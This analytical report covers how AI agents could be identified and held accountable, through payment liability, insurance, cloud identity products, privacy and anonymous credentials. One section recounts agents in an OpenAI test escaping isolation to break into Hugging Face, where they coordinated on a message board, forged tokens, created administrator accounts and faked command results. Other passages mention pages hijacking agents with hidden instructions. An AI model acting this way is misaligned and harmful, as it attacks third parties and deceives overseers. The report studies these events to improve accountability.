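A liability shift moves a loss to whichever party failed to use an agreed safeguard. Suresh wrote in mid-2026 that "no liability shift exists yet" for agent purchases. The Know Your Agent announcement does not specify who pays for losses, and Verifiable Intent excludes dispute resolution from its scope.

Older rules already reward some identification, though. The issuer generally bears fraud losses when a registered agent pays with a properly authenticated token, but the merchant usually bears them when an agent types card details into a checkout form. The merchant could move that risk to the issuer with 3-D Secure, a check that may require a one-time code from the cardholder, but FBT Gibbons explains that an agent often can't complete it. Merchants therefore have a reason to prefer registered agents, although registration protects them only against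 fraud claims and doesn't settle who pays when a genuine agent buys the wrong thing.

Chargeflow reports that Visa's rule 4.1.23.10 holds the cardholder responsible for a registered agent provider's actions as if she had made the payment herself. A merchant could cite the rule if she claimed that she never authorised an order. But Visa has not set a separate procedure for such disputes or said how much weight issuers should give the rule. The cardholder might still have rights under Regulation Z if she complained that the goods weren't what she had agreed to buy.

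The rule gives customers only a weak reason to use registered agents, since it makes customers responsible for a registered provider's mistakes. American Express offers a better reason by promising that "in the future" it will protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error, if the agent is registered and sends the customer's authenticated intent. In the shoe example, the customer might then get her money back without claiming fraud. In spring 2026, American Express' *The next generation of commerce* listed the technical specification for registering agents as still under development. The company has not said whether it or the merchant will pay for these errors.

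None of these rules moves the loss to the deployer. Large merchants can shift it by contract, Goodwin notes, but small ones usually lack the bargaining power. At a panel in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Such a rule would give deployers a reason to record instructions carefully, because without records they couldn't show that their agents had followed the instructions.

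Agents can also pay outside the card system. With x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, an agent can pay a website instantly in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. FBT Gibbons points out that these payments carry no right to a chargeback. The customer bears the loss first and has to find someone to sue, so she would need an identifier more than the website's owner does.

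### The chip-card precedent

The card networks have used a liability shift, a change in who pays for fraud, to encourage adoption of a safeguard without requiring it. Until October 2015, if a thief copied the magnetic stripe of a US card and used the copy in a shop, the issuer usually paid. From 1 October, the shop paid if the card had a chip and the shop's terminal couldn't read it. The issuer still paid if the terminal could read chips but the issuer's card had no chip.

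Visa counted 392,000 US merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and more than three million by the end of 2018. It reported that losses from counterfeit cards at merchants that had upgraded were 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. Visa's own figures don't separate the effect of the liability shift from that of chips becoming more common anyway. Adoption was uneven. Replacing the card readers in fuel pumps was expensive, and the networks put off the deadline for them until 2021.

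Criminals turned to purchases that a chip could not protect. The Federal Reserve's 2018 study *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, mostly online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud therefore rose in the first full year after the liability shift. The shift explains only part of the increase in remote fraud, because online shopping was also growing.

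A similar rule for agents could make the deployer pay for a disputed order if its agent presented no valid identifier, and the merchant pay if it ignored a valid one. Each side would then have a reason to adopt identifiers without waiting for the other, which would help with the stand-off that Ozment and Schechter described. Fraud would probably move again, to agents that pass for people in an ordinary browser or pay in stablecoins.

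Chip cards are an imperfect comparison. By 2015, they had a finished technical standard and years of use in Europe, while the Know Your Agent framework had no specifications when its backers announced it. A chip also verifies only that the card is genuine. Many disputes over agents will concern whether a genuine agent did what a genuine customer wanted, and an identifier alone can't settle those disputes. The networks would have to decide which records count as proof and how long deployers must keep them.

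### What identifiers could give insurers

An insurer that covers a deployer or a shop takes on part of the loss, and it can charge more or refuse to pay if the customer lacks a safeguard. Identifiers could help the insurer in several ways.

To set a price, an insurer needs to know how much activity it is covering. A deployer that ran 10,000 agent sessions last year may run 10 million this year. The insurer could count instance identifiers, much as a car insurer uses mileage, or ask for the deployer's billing records, which would be easier to obtain. But a deployer that wants a low premium has a reason to understate its activity, and the insurer could partly check the deployer's figures against identifiers that shops have recorded.

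An insurer handling a claim has to establish what happened, and may want to recover its payment from whoever was at fault. If a malicious page hijacks an agent's session and uses it to place 500 false orders, the shop's insurer would want to know which deployer ran the agent, whether that deployer had ignored earlier warnings, and which page carried the hidden instructions. The insurer can learn the first from a deployer identifier but needs the session's log for the other two.

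Insurers also worry about one fault causing many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 200 deployers for $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a full loss in a given year. The insurer expects to pay $2 million a year. If the losses are independent, more than ten claims in one year would be extremely unlikely. But if 140 of the deployers use the same model and their risk comes from a single flaw in it, the expected payout is the same, but each year there is a 1% chance that the insurer owes at least $140 million. To detect this risk, the insurer needs to know which model each deployer uses. It could learn that from an attribute attached to a deployer identifier or from a question on the application form.

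Instance identifiers would be most useful to insurers for investigating claims and recovering money, especially when agents from several companies were involved in the same loss.

### Exclusions, AI policies and certification

Some insurers have declined to cover AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, issued optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, for use from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drew up a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes. It would rule out coverage for claims connected with almost any use of AI.

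An insurance exclusion for mistakes by AI can discourage policyholders from adopting instance identifiers. Suppose a travel agency's AI agent books the wrong flights for a group, and the agency's policy covers mistakes by staff but not by AI. If an instance identifier proves that the AI agent made the booking, the insurer could deny the claim.

Other insurers sell cover for AI specifically. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI system performs worse than expected. The same year, another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, published AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and tied insurance to an independent audit against it. Companies that follow the standard log what their AI systems do, which would make an instance identifier easier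 to add, but they can keep these logs without showing outsiders any identifier.

As announced, none of these products required an instance identifier. Insurers also set conditions in private questionnaires and negotiations, so an insurer may ask for something similar without saying so publicly.

Insurers may be slow to require instance identifiers, if their experience with cyber insurance is a guide. MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan found in *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge*, a 2021 study for the Royal United Services Institute, that insurance had improved companies' security less than its supporters had hoped. Insurers had little reliable data on which safeguards prevent losses, and an insurer that asked too much of its customers could lose them to a less demanding rival.

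Insurers became stricter after ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, caused heavy losses around 2020. Many began to insist on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. In 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel the policy of a manufacturer hit by ransomware, arguing that the company had misstated its use of this safeguard. The two sides then agreed to the cancellation.

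When insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, it was already cheap and widely available, and their past claims suggested that its absence led to losses. Instance identifiers have no common standard yet, and few if any insurers can have enough claims to estimate how much the identifiers would reduce losses. Insurers are more likely to start by requiring logs and deployer identifiers, which companies can already provide.

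### Traceable records as legal exposure

Insurers and victims want identifiers because they can help trace harm to a deployer, and a deployer may avoid them for the same reason. To sue a deployer, a victim has to know which company ran the agent and show what the agent did. Even a technically skilled victim can have trouble identifying the company, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026.

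Once plaintiffs know whom to sue, they can bring several kinds of claims. PYMNTS, drawing on an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes claims that an agent was defectively designed, lacked adequate safeguards or came without proper warnings. Florida's attorney general has used this theory against OpenAI. A court also let discrimination claims against Workday proceed on the theory that its screening software acted as an agent of the employers who used it. A log of an agent ignoring a clear instruction could be the main evidence in such a case.

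The same log can protect a careful deployer. Goodwin advises companies that offer agent payments to keep retrievable records of what the user approved, because disputes over an agent's authority will depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and "what records exist". A log makes it easier to rebut a customer who falsely claims that the agent acted without approval. But a deployer can keep its logs private and produce them when they help its case. An instance identifier weakens that advantage because the other side can use it to request the right log, which a court can order the company to hand over.

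Suppose an agent causes $10,000 of harm once in every 125,000 tasks. Without session records, victims trace the agent and prove their case 10% of the time, so the deployer expects to pay $1,000 per incident. With instance identifiers and logs, victims can trace every incident, and the logs show that the deployer was at fault in 60% of them, so it expects to pay $6,000. The extra $5,000 is four cents a task, the figure the earlier model used for the cost of being traceable. Issuing the identifiers costs another cent a task, or $1,250 per incident.

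Now suppose the law makes a deployer pay for the whole loss if a victim can show that its agent was involved and it can't produce the session's records. The EU's 2024 product liability directive has a related rule, under which courts presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. Card networks already treat merchants in a similar way, since a merchant without evidence usually loses a chargeback. If deployers sign their requests and victims can therefore name the company in 80% of cases, the comparison changes:

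| Rule | Deployer's expected cost per incident without session records | With session records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Victim must prove fault | $1,000 | $7,250 |
| Deployer pays if records are missing | $8,000 | $7,250 |

The deployer now saves $750 per incident by keeping records and issuing identifiers. A worse deployer, whose agents are at fault in 90% of incidents, would still prefer to have no records, because its costs would be $10,250 per incident with them and $8,000 without. To change its choice, the law would have to add a penalty of more than about $2,800 each time a victim traced an incident to a deployer that had no records.

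The rule also depends on victims knowing which company to name. If they could name it in only 10% of cases because traffic was unsigned, a deployer with the original 60% fault rate would save money by keeping session records only if awards for a $10,000 loss exceeded $72,500.

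## Cloud providers and AI companies as issuers of identifiers

Legal risk gives deployers a reason not to keep session records, but they need those records to run their own agents. Companies may therefore adopt identifiers internally, as organisations once did with SSH, long before they reveal them to outsiders.

### What a company gains by identifying its own agents

Suppose an accounting department has one agent that reads invoices and another that pays them. If both use the same login, a malicious instruction hidden in an invoice could make the first agent send a payment. With separate identities, the company can let the first agent read invoices but deny it access to the bank account. One identity per deployed agent is enough here, because every session of the invoice reader needs the same permissions.

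Billing and fault-finding often need more detail. Suppose the invoice reader runs 2,000 sessions a month for $1,000, and then the bill doubles. If the records cover only the agent as a whole, the company can't tell why. Session records might show that 1,999 sessions cost about 50 cents each and that one got stuck in a loop and cost $1,000. If the company notices in time, it can stop that session and leave the others running.

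Chan and colleagues expect agent ID systems to be harder to adopt between organisations than within one, because different organisations may choose incompatible versions. Agent IDs are useful only to parties that can recognise them, and within a company the same managers can decide who issues the IDs and which systems must read them.

### Identity products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon

The large cloud providers, which rent out the computers many agents run on, now also offer identities for those agents. Microsoft's product, Entra Agent ID, is generally available and gives an agent an account in a company's directory, much like an employee's. In Microsoft's example, a company deploys a "Sales Assistant Agent" separately for North America, South America, large customers, small businesses and start-ups. Each of the five deployments gets its own identity, created from a shared template called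 a blueprint. An administrator can disable all five at once through the blueprint. Each identity can also list a sponsor, the person or group to contact if the agent is involved in a security incident.

Microsoft's *entra-agent-id*, a guide for developers, describes this as one identity "per agent instance", but "instance" there seems to mean a deployed agent, not a chat session. If 200 salespeople use the North American assistant, all their sessions share its identity. When the agent acts for a logged-in user, its access token names both the agent and the user, so the company can tell the 200 users apart. Those two names aren't enough to distinguish two sessions run by the same salesperson.

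Google Cloud derives an agent's identifier from the cloud resource that hosts the agent. The identifier follows SPIFFE, a standard for identifying software, and comes with a certificate that Google renews every 24 hours. Google ties access tokens to the certificate, so a thief who copies a token can't use it elsewhere. If a company deletes an agent and deploys an exact copy, the copy gets a new identifier and the company has to grant its permissions again. But all sessions of the same deployed agent share one identifier.

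Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a service called AgentCore Identity. In *AgentCore Identity terminology*, AWS says an identity represents "a logical application or workload", whatever hardware it runs on. The service stores the logins an agent collects, and only the same agent acting for the same user can retrieve them.

| Product | What one identity covers | Link to the user | Where it works |
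| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | One deployed agent | Token names the user when the agent acts for one | The customer's own directory |
| Google Cloud Agent Identity | One deployed agent, at one cloud resource | Logs show the user as well as the agent | Google's cloud; many outside tools need a separate login |
| AWS AgentCore Identity | One logical application | Token contains both identities | Services that accept tokens signed by AWS |

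All three products identify something narrower than a deployer and broader than an instance. A company that wants to tell sessions apart has to add its own session code.

### How these products tie customers to one cloud

Microsoft's agent identities can obtain tokens only in the directory where the customer created them. A software supplier can publish one blueprint to many customers, but each customer creates separate identities from it in its own directory. Two companies that use the same sales assistant therefore have no common identifier for it.

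Moving to another cloud can take a lot of work. If a company runs 300 agents on Google's cloud, each with six permissions, and moves them all, it has to give each agent a new identity and set up 1,800 permissions again. At ten minutes per permission, that would take 300 hours. Scripts could do much of it, but older logs would still contain the old identifiers, so an investigator would need a list that matches old identifiers to new ones.

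AWS's *Manage workload identities with AgentCore Identity* describes Amazon's identities as "environment-agnostic", meaning they don't depend on particular infrastructure. NHIMG, which comments on identity systems for software, objects that an agent running outside AWS still needs AWS credentials and APIs to use these identities. Both descriptions can be accurate, since the agent can run elsewhere but its owner has to remain an AWS customer to identify it. According to Tutorials Dojo, the service costs nothing extra for customers who use it through AWS's own systems for running or connecting agents, while those who call it directly pay per request.

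Companies can link identities across clouds, but the work differs for each cloud. Notes from a Microsoft project that connects Google-hosted agents to Entra describe separate methods for Google, AWS and the business-software company ServiceNow. AWS's virtual machines, for example, can't issue the login tokens needed for the link, so another AWS service has to issue them.

Lock-in gives cloud providers a reason to promote agent identities and keep them cheap, but much less reason to help a shop or a rival cloud read them. For deployed agents, the likely result is rapid growth in identifiers that nobody outside the customer's company can use.

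### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Some of them broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

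Hugging Face, the victim, could see much less. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes more than 17,000 recorded events from a swarm of short-lived computing environments. The company could tell that an AI system was responsible, but not which model the system used. Earlier accounts had put the number of attacking agents at one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

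OpenAI didn't know that its own agents were responsible either. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server. Those matches pointed to OpenAI's agents. A signature might not have identified them any sooner, because the agents sent some of their traffic through other companies' services, which wouldn't necessarily have passed the signature on.

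OpenAI then had to work out which agents had done what. It had transcripts of individual agents' runs, but the message board did not reliably show which run had produced which message. Agents signed messages with names they had made up, and METR at first mistook one name, PHASEONE, for a project stage. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had deliberately given many research agents the same login for the server where the first message boards appeared. It stopped giving new runs this login a few days before the attack, but the agents found another way to post.

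METR therefore had to match messages to transcripts by their content. It began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR could trace only three of 15 sampled messages about the attack to these transcripts, and a larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then searched for every run that had used the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR's analysis software found the exact action behind 93 and the probable agent behind six more.

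The remaining gaps show how hard it is to reconstruct a session afterwards. Some messages came from scripts that apparently kept posting after an agent's transcript had ended. Two came from a period that a system reset had erased, and the agent that wrote them later found them but didn't remember sending them. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so METR estimated it. At least 96 transcripts contained command results that the agents had faked.

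OpenAI gave METR free credits to run its models, and METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth, or roughly $300 per transcript. This figure excludes the researchers' time, but it covers a study of the agents' reasoning and cooperation as well as the tracing of messages.

If the server had labeled each message with an identifier for the run that sent it, investigators could have looked up the sender instead of searching for it. The identifier would have to come from a system that the agents couldn't alter. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, and some agents had forged login tokens, so the agents could probably have forged any identifier under their control.

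Recording only which agents created which sub-agents would have left out much of the cooperation. Of 30 agents that METR sampled, nine had received tasks that traced back to one coordinating agent, but OpenAI had launched those agents separately; the coordinating agent hadn't created them. To record such relationships, a deployer would also have to log which agents gave instructions to which others.

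An instance identifier would also have been a poor tool for stopping the attack, because hundreds of agents were cooperating and new ones kept joining. OpenAI responded on 20 July by halting the whole test, and it is now building tools to stop runs by workload, type of agent or task. Identifying instances is more useful for working out responsibility, since about 500 of the 1,200 agents used the message board without joining the attack. METR also found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. Customers would want to know that this model was involved, although the version in the test ran with fewer safeguards.

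### Why an internal identifier rarely leaves the company

OpenAI's transcripts were no use to Hugging Face until the two companies compared evidence. The same would be true of most internal identifiers, partly for technical reasons. For example, an agent on Google's cloud uses its Google identity to reach Google's services, but it may use an ordinary password-like key to reach an outside tool, so the tool's owner sees the key and not the agent's identifier.

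Even if the identifier reached the recipient, it would mean little to them, because only the deployer can open the log it refers to. A shop could quote the identifier in a complaint, but it would still need some reason to expect the deployer to answer.

The deployer gets the internal benefits whether or not it shows the identifier to anyone. In the earlier model, issuing an identifier cost one cent per task and being traceable cost four. If a company already has internal identifiers, adding one to an outgoing request might cost only 0.2 cents. For a task worth $0.50, the improvement in access needed to justify disclosure would then fall from 10 percentage points to 8.4. Internal adoption therefore removes most of the issuing cost but not the larger cost of being traceable.

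### What identifiers cost the deployer

Generating a random string is easy, but getting every tool, log and sub-agent to carry it takes engineering work. Even a large provider can take time to do this. Microsoft acknowledges that the activity logs for Graph, its interface to customers' data, don't separate agents from other identity types. Some agent requests appear as applications and others as users, so an administrator has to compare the activity logs with the sign-in logs to find out which requests came from agents.

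AWS's prices are what customers pay for identities, and METR's $400,000 was for investigating one incident without adequate identifiers. Neither figure measures what instance identifiers cost to run, but rough arithmetic shows which parts are likely to be expensive.

Suppose a deployer runs a million sessions a day, keeps each log for a year, and pays $0.02 a month to store a gigabyte. If each session produces 80 kilobytes of text, the logs take up about 29 terabytes and cost less than $600 a month to store. Adding ten megabytes of screenshots per session would raise the cost to about $74,000 a month, or a quarter of a cent per session. Storage is therefore cheap for text and a noticeable expense for agents that browse visually, though it still costs much less than the one cent per task spent on running the model.

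Instance identifiers could raise the total cost of answering complaints, even if each complaint becomes cheaper to handle. If outsiders send 100 complaints a day, and an employee paid $40 an hour needs an hour to find each session, the deployer spends $4,000 a day. If each complaint quotes an instance identifier, the employee might need only 15 minutes, which cuts the daily cost to $1,000. But people are more likely to complain when they can point to a particular session, and if the number rises to 500 a day, the deployer spends $5,000.

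Someone also has to keep attributes up to date, as the outdated GPT-4 system card showed. If a company replaces an agent on Google's cloud, somebody has to move any safety certificate from the old identifier to the new one, and the old agent's permissions remain until somebody deletes them. A Microsoft sponsor may change jobs, leaving nobody responsible for the agent. The work grows with the number of attributes and how often they need updating, so a deployer that releases a new version every week has a reason to attach very few.

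Identifiers can also reveal information that competitors want. If a deployer numbers its sessions in order, a shop that sees session 4,000,000 on Monday and session 4,900,000 on Tuesday can infer that the deployer ran about 900,000 sessions in between. Random strings prevent this. Links to sub-agents are harder to disguise because they show how the deployer divides up a task. An attribute that names the model could also show that the deployer gives simple jobs to a cheaper model. METR's report omits part of several agents' names because OpenAI considered that part intellectual property. OpenAI also limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

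Tracking becomes hardest when a task passes through several companies. A travel company's agent might ask a hotel service's agent to find a room, and that agent might ask a payment company's agent to hold a deposit. AWS uses the term "identity propagation" for passing identity information along such a chain, and notes that agents often cross between systems with different login rules. Each company has to record the identifier it received and pass on one that the next company can use. If each handover preserves the link 90% of the time, an investigator can trace only about two thirds of four-handover chains from start to finish. One careless company can therefore make the others' records much less useful while suffering little of the harm itself.

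### What deployers disclose now

The 2025 AI Agent Index, the broadest count so far, found that few agents published enough information for a site to verify them, and only one signed its requests. In April 2026, Cloudflare named four companies that sign requests. The Index counted individual agents, while Cloudflare was giving examples of platforms, so the two figures can't be compared to measure growth in signing.

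A platform's signature can reveal less than a deployer's. If a travel company runs its agent on AWS, a signature from AWS lets a site verify that the request came from AWS's infrastructure, but the site may not know which business runs the agent.

| Agent or platform | What a website can check | What it learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT agent | Signature linked to chatgpt.com | Deployer |
| AWS and Cloudflare platforms | Platform's signature | Platform, but not always the business using it |
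| Anthropic's page fetcher | Published internet addresses | Deployer |
| Perplexity's Comet, August 2025 | Only a name it shared with Chrome | Nothing reliable |
| Meta's Muse, September 2026 | No User-Agent name of its own | Nothing from the name, though Amazon recognised it anyway |

None of these signals identifies a user or a session. They also cover only certain products, and a deployer may run many other agents. For example, OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT agent, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an internal test that was not supposed to reach the internet.

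Cloudflare argues that companies running large crawlers and cloud platforms often have little privacy to protect, so they give up less by being traceable than a service that acts for individuals does. This may explain why some platforms were among the first to sign.

Two parts of the same company can have opposite interests. AWS signs agent traffic because its customers want access to other companies' websites, while Amazon's shop blocks outside agents that threaten its advertising and its own assistants. If a rival's shopping agent ran on AWS and carried its signature, Amazon's shop could use that signature to help detect and block the agent.

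## Privacy, self-run agents and control over who issues identifiers

Deployers decide whether to issue identifiers, but some of the drawbacks affect people who have no part in that decision. Users become easier to track. People who run their own agents may lose access to websites because no company vouches for them, and small firms may need a much larger firm's approval before sites will serve their agents.

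### How an identifier can work like a tracking cookie

Suppose a woman has a medical condition and is looking for a new job without her employer's knowledge, much like the traveller in Flanagan's example. Her agent runs for months and presents the same identifier, X91, at every site.

1. The agent searches an airline's site for flights that allow portable oxygen equipment. It doesn't log in, so the airline records the search only under X91.
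2. It looks up vacancies in Leeds, and the recruitment site records that search under X91 too.
3. It books a hotel room in Leeds. The hotel records her name and email address next to X91.
4. A data broker buys all three sets of records and matches them by identifier. The broker can now attach her name to the medical need and the job search.

Advertisers have long done something similar with cookies, short pieces of text that a site stores in a visitor's browser. A browser returns a cookie only to the site that set it, but an advertiser whose content appears on thousands of sites can read its own cookie from all of them. Jackson, a cryptography engineer, notes in Mozilla's *PACT* that privacy-focused browsers have spent the last decade restricting this tracking. An identifier that an agent sends everywhere would bring such tracking back. Sites could combine their records without an advertiser's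 help, and the user couldn't clear the identifier as she can her cookies, because the deployer issues it.

Agents can also reveal more than a browsing history does. Flanagan points out that their requests may show what someone was trying to achieve and under what constraints. For example, a request for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition reveals much more about a person than a visit to an airline's site.

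Chan and colleagues see risks even if no site learns the user's name. The times and details in an incident report may be enough to identify the user. A site could rank users by traits associated with fraud and refuse honest people who share them. A government could also force the deployer to reveal the account behind an identifier. Deployers already keep accounts and logs, so identifiers don't create that last risk, but they would let an agency holding a website's records ask the deployer whose account is behind a particular identifier.

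### What short-lived and site-specific identifiers give up

The tracking risk depends on how many sites see the same identifier. Suppose an agent visits 40 sites in a month, in 20 sessions of two sites each. If it uses one identifier throughout, any two of the 40 sites can combine their records, which makes 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. With a new identifier for each session, only the two sites in the same session can combine theirs, which leaves 20 pairs.

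| Identifier | Pairs of sites that can combine records | What outsiders can't do without the deployer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same one everywhere | 780 | Nothing lost |
| New one for each session | 20 | Connect one session to the next |
| Different one for each site | 0 | Recognise the agent at a second site |
| Different one for each site and session | 0 | Either of these |

A deployer can make site-specific identifiers by using a secret key to scramble the session's number together with the site's domain. An airline might see K3 and a hotel P8, and only the deployer could tell that both refer to the same session. If the agent floods the hotel with false bookings, the hotel can quote P8 and the deployer can find the right log as easily as if every site saw the same identifier.

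But sites can no longer act together. The hotel can't warn the airline about P8, because the airline has never seen that code. Police with complaints from both would have to ask the deployer whether one session was responsible, and a slow or dishonest deployer could hold up the investigation. Deployers could protect users further by deleting the link between identifiers and accounts after, say, 30 days. But then they couldn't help with many card disputes, for which Visa's rules require order confirmations to stay available for at least 120 days.

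Two shops can link a customer who gives both the same email address, even if the customer's agent uses a different identifier at each. Where agents log in or pay, any identifier adds little to the information sites can already combine, so the choice of identifier matters most for browsing without an account. Even there, refusing all identifiers doesn't guarantee privacy. According to Mozilla, many sites whose operators worry about bots now ask visitors for an email address, make them log in or tell them to switch off their VPN. Cloudflare expects some sites to require an account for all content if they can't otherwise control automated traffic.

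### The rate limit trilemma

Cloudflare describes the conflict between privacy and control as a "rate limit trilemma". It argues that a system for controlling access can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three.

The web is decentralised and anonymous by default, so a client that a site has blocked can return as a new visitor and lose nothing. Cloudflare's example of a decentralised and accountable system is logging in through another company's account, which reveals the visit to that company. Web Bot Auth may be a better example, since anyone with a domain can sign requests, but the signature shows sites who they are. A system that is both anonymous and accountable probably needs somebody to make and enforce rules, and Cloudflare knows of no such system in wide use.

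This conflict exists because sites can deter misuse only if new identities are scarce, and someone has to vouch that they are.

Scarcity comes in degrees, however. Suppose a site allows each new credential L requests before it decides whether to allow more. An abuser gains g from each request, and another credential costs C. Abuse stops paying when

L · g < C

If g = $0.50 and C = $5, the site can allow nine requests. Many independent companies could sell such credentials without telling the site who bought them. The system would be fairly decentralised and anonymous, and accountable up to a value of $5. It wouldn't deter a fraudster who expects $10 from a single booking, and honest newcomers would have to pay the $5 too. The trilemma therefore rules out having all three properties in full, but a system can have some of each. Cloudflare seems to agree, since it calls decentralisation mandatory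 on the open web while working on credentials meant to be anonymous and accountable.

"Accountable" also has two meanings here, and anonymous credentials support only one of them. They let a site slow down or refuse a client that has used up its allowance, because the site only has to know that the allowance is gone. Holding a person responsible for a loss requires finding that person, which anonymous credentials deliberately prevent.

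### How anonymous credentials work

Cloudflare first used Privacy Pass to spare users of Tor, a network that hides people's internet addresses, some of its CAPTCHAs. A visitor passes a check once, receives a batch of tokens, and spends one on each later visit instead of repeating the check. The issuer signs the tokens without seeing them. One version uses RSA, a common signature method, which can be shown with very small numbers:

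1. The issuer publishes the numbers 33 and 3, and keeps the number 7 secret.
2. The visitor's browser picks a token, 17, and a random number, 2, to disguise it. It calculates 17 × 2³ = 136, divides by 33, and sends the issuer the remainder, 4.
3. The issuer signs by raising 4 to its secret power. 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33.
4. The browser divides 16 by its random number and gets 8, which is a valid signature for 17.
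5. The site checks the signature with the published numbers. 8³ = 512 leaves a remainder of 17, so the token is genuine.

The issuer has seen 4 and 16, while the site sees 17 and 8. For any token, some random number would have produced the same 4, so the issuer and the site can't match the 17 to the 4 even if they pool their records. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

Cloudflare handles billions of these tokens a day, mainly for services that hide users' internet addresses. A site that receives one can verify that an issuer it trusts has checked the visitor, but it doesn't learn who the visitor is or what else they have visited. But the tokens are hard to cancel. If a visitor receives 100 and misbehaves while using the second, the remaining 98 still work.

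Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) replace the batch with one credential that works a fixed number of times. Under the IETF specification (2026), a site can't link one use to another or to the moment when the visitor received the credential. However, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) explains that if a client goes over its allowance, the site can link the extra uses.

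ARC may never come into wide use. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026) describes how to issue the credentials, but the IETF group responsible stopped work on ARC on 22 July. The group had been unable to develop an attractive version that would stay unlinkable against quantum computers. Without that property, a site could store today's requests and perhaps link them years later with a quantum computer.

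Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) let a site change a visitor's allowance in response to their behaviour. In the design described in *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026), a client receives credits and can spend them in portions, and the issuer can't link one transaction to another. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) adapts the method to Privacy Pass.

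Suppose a shop gives each newcomer 20 credits and charges one to view a page and five to hold an item in the cart. When an agent asks to hold a coat, it proves that it has at least five credits without revealing its balance. The shop then sends back an updated credential. It can add credits if the agent has behaved well, take some away if it hasn't, or end the agent's access by sending nothing back.

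### The PACT proposal

Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) would combine these methods into a system for the whole web. Jackson posted the idea in December 2025, according to a mailing-list digest (W3C, 2025). Cloudflare announced on 22 June 2026 that it would develop PACT with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify. PACT was still not in use at the end of July, according to *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026).

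Mozilla's version works in three steps:

1. A company that has a relationship with the user that would be hard to fake in bulk, such as a VPN provider she pays, acts as an "Anchor". It gives her browser tokens called Endorsements.
2. When she visits a shop, her browser exchanges an Endorsement for a Credential from the shop's "Moderator", which sets the rate limits. The Moderator is often the shop itself. It learns that one of the Anchors it trusts has vouched for her, but not which one.
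3. Her browser presents the Credential as she uses the site. The Moderator can raise or lower its balance without seeing it, as in ACT.

An agent can carry its user's Credentials, so the user loses access if the agent misbehaves. Or the deployer can act as an Anchor and vouch for its own agents. In either case, the Credential doesn't identify the visiting instance to the site.

PACT hides the Anchor because a list of the companies that vouch for someone could be enough to recognise them. But a Moderator that can't tell Anchors apart has to give every newcomer the same starting allowance, and Mozilla expects the weakest Anchor to determine how large that is. In the earlier example, a site could allow nine requests because another credential cost an abuser $5. If the site also accepts an Anchor whose Endorsements cost $1, it can allow only one request. Sites therefore have a reason to accept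 few Anchors, which works against the open system Mozilla wants. Mozilla proposes to address this by collecting encrypted reports that would show how much abuse comes through each Anchor without revealing which one a user relied on.

### Whether these credentials can help an investigator

| Credential | What the site can verify | What it can't learn from the credential | Use in an investigation |
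| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy Pass token | A trusted issuer has checked the visitor | Who the visitor is, or their other visits | Points to an issuer that can't match the token to a visitor |
| ARC | The visitor is within a fixed limit | Which requests within the limit came from the same visitor | Links only the requests over the limit |
| ACT | The visitor has enough credits | The balance, or which requests came from the same visitor | Can stop a visitor but not trace one |
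| PACT | The visitor's Credential is in good standing | The same as ACT, and which Anchor vouched | As ACT, plus total abuse for each Anchor |

None of these credentials can replace an instance identifier. Suppose a hijacked agent places 500 false orders at 50 shops, and its credits run out after ten orders at each shop. The credentials limit each shop's loss, but no shop can use them to prove that its ten orders came from one agent, and police can't use them to tell whether there is one culprit or 500. Rescorla and Barnes, who would use similar credentials for bots, acknowledge that their system doesn't support audits of a bot's behaviour or lists of banned bots.

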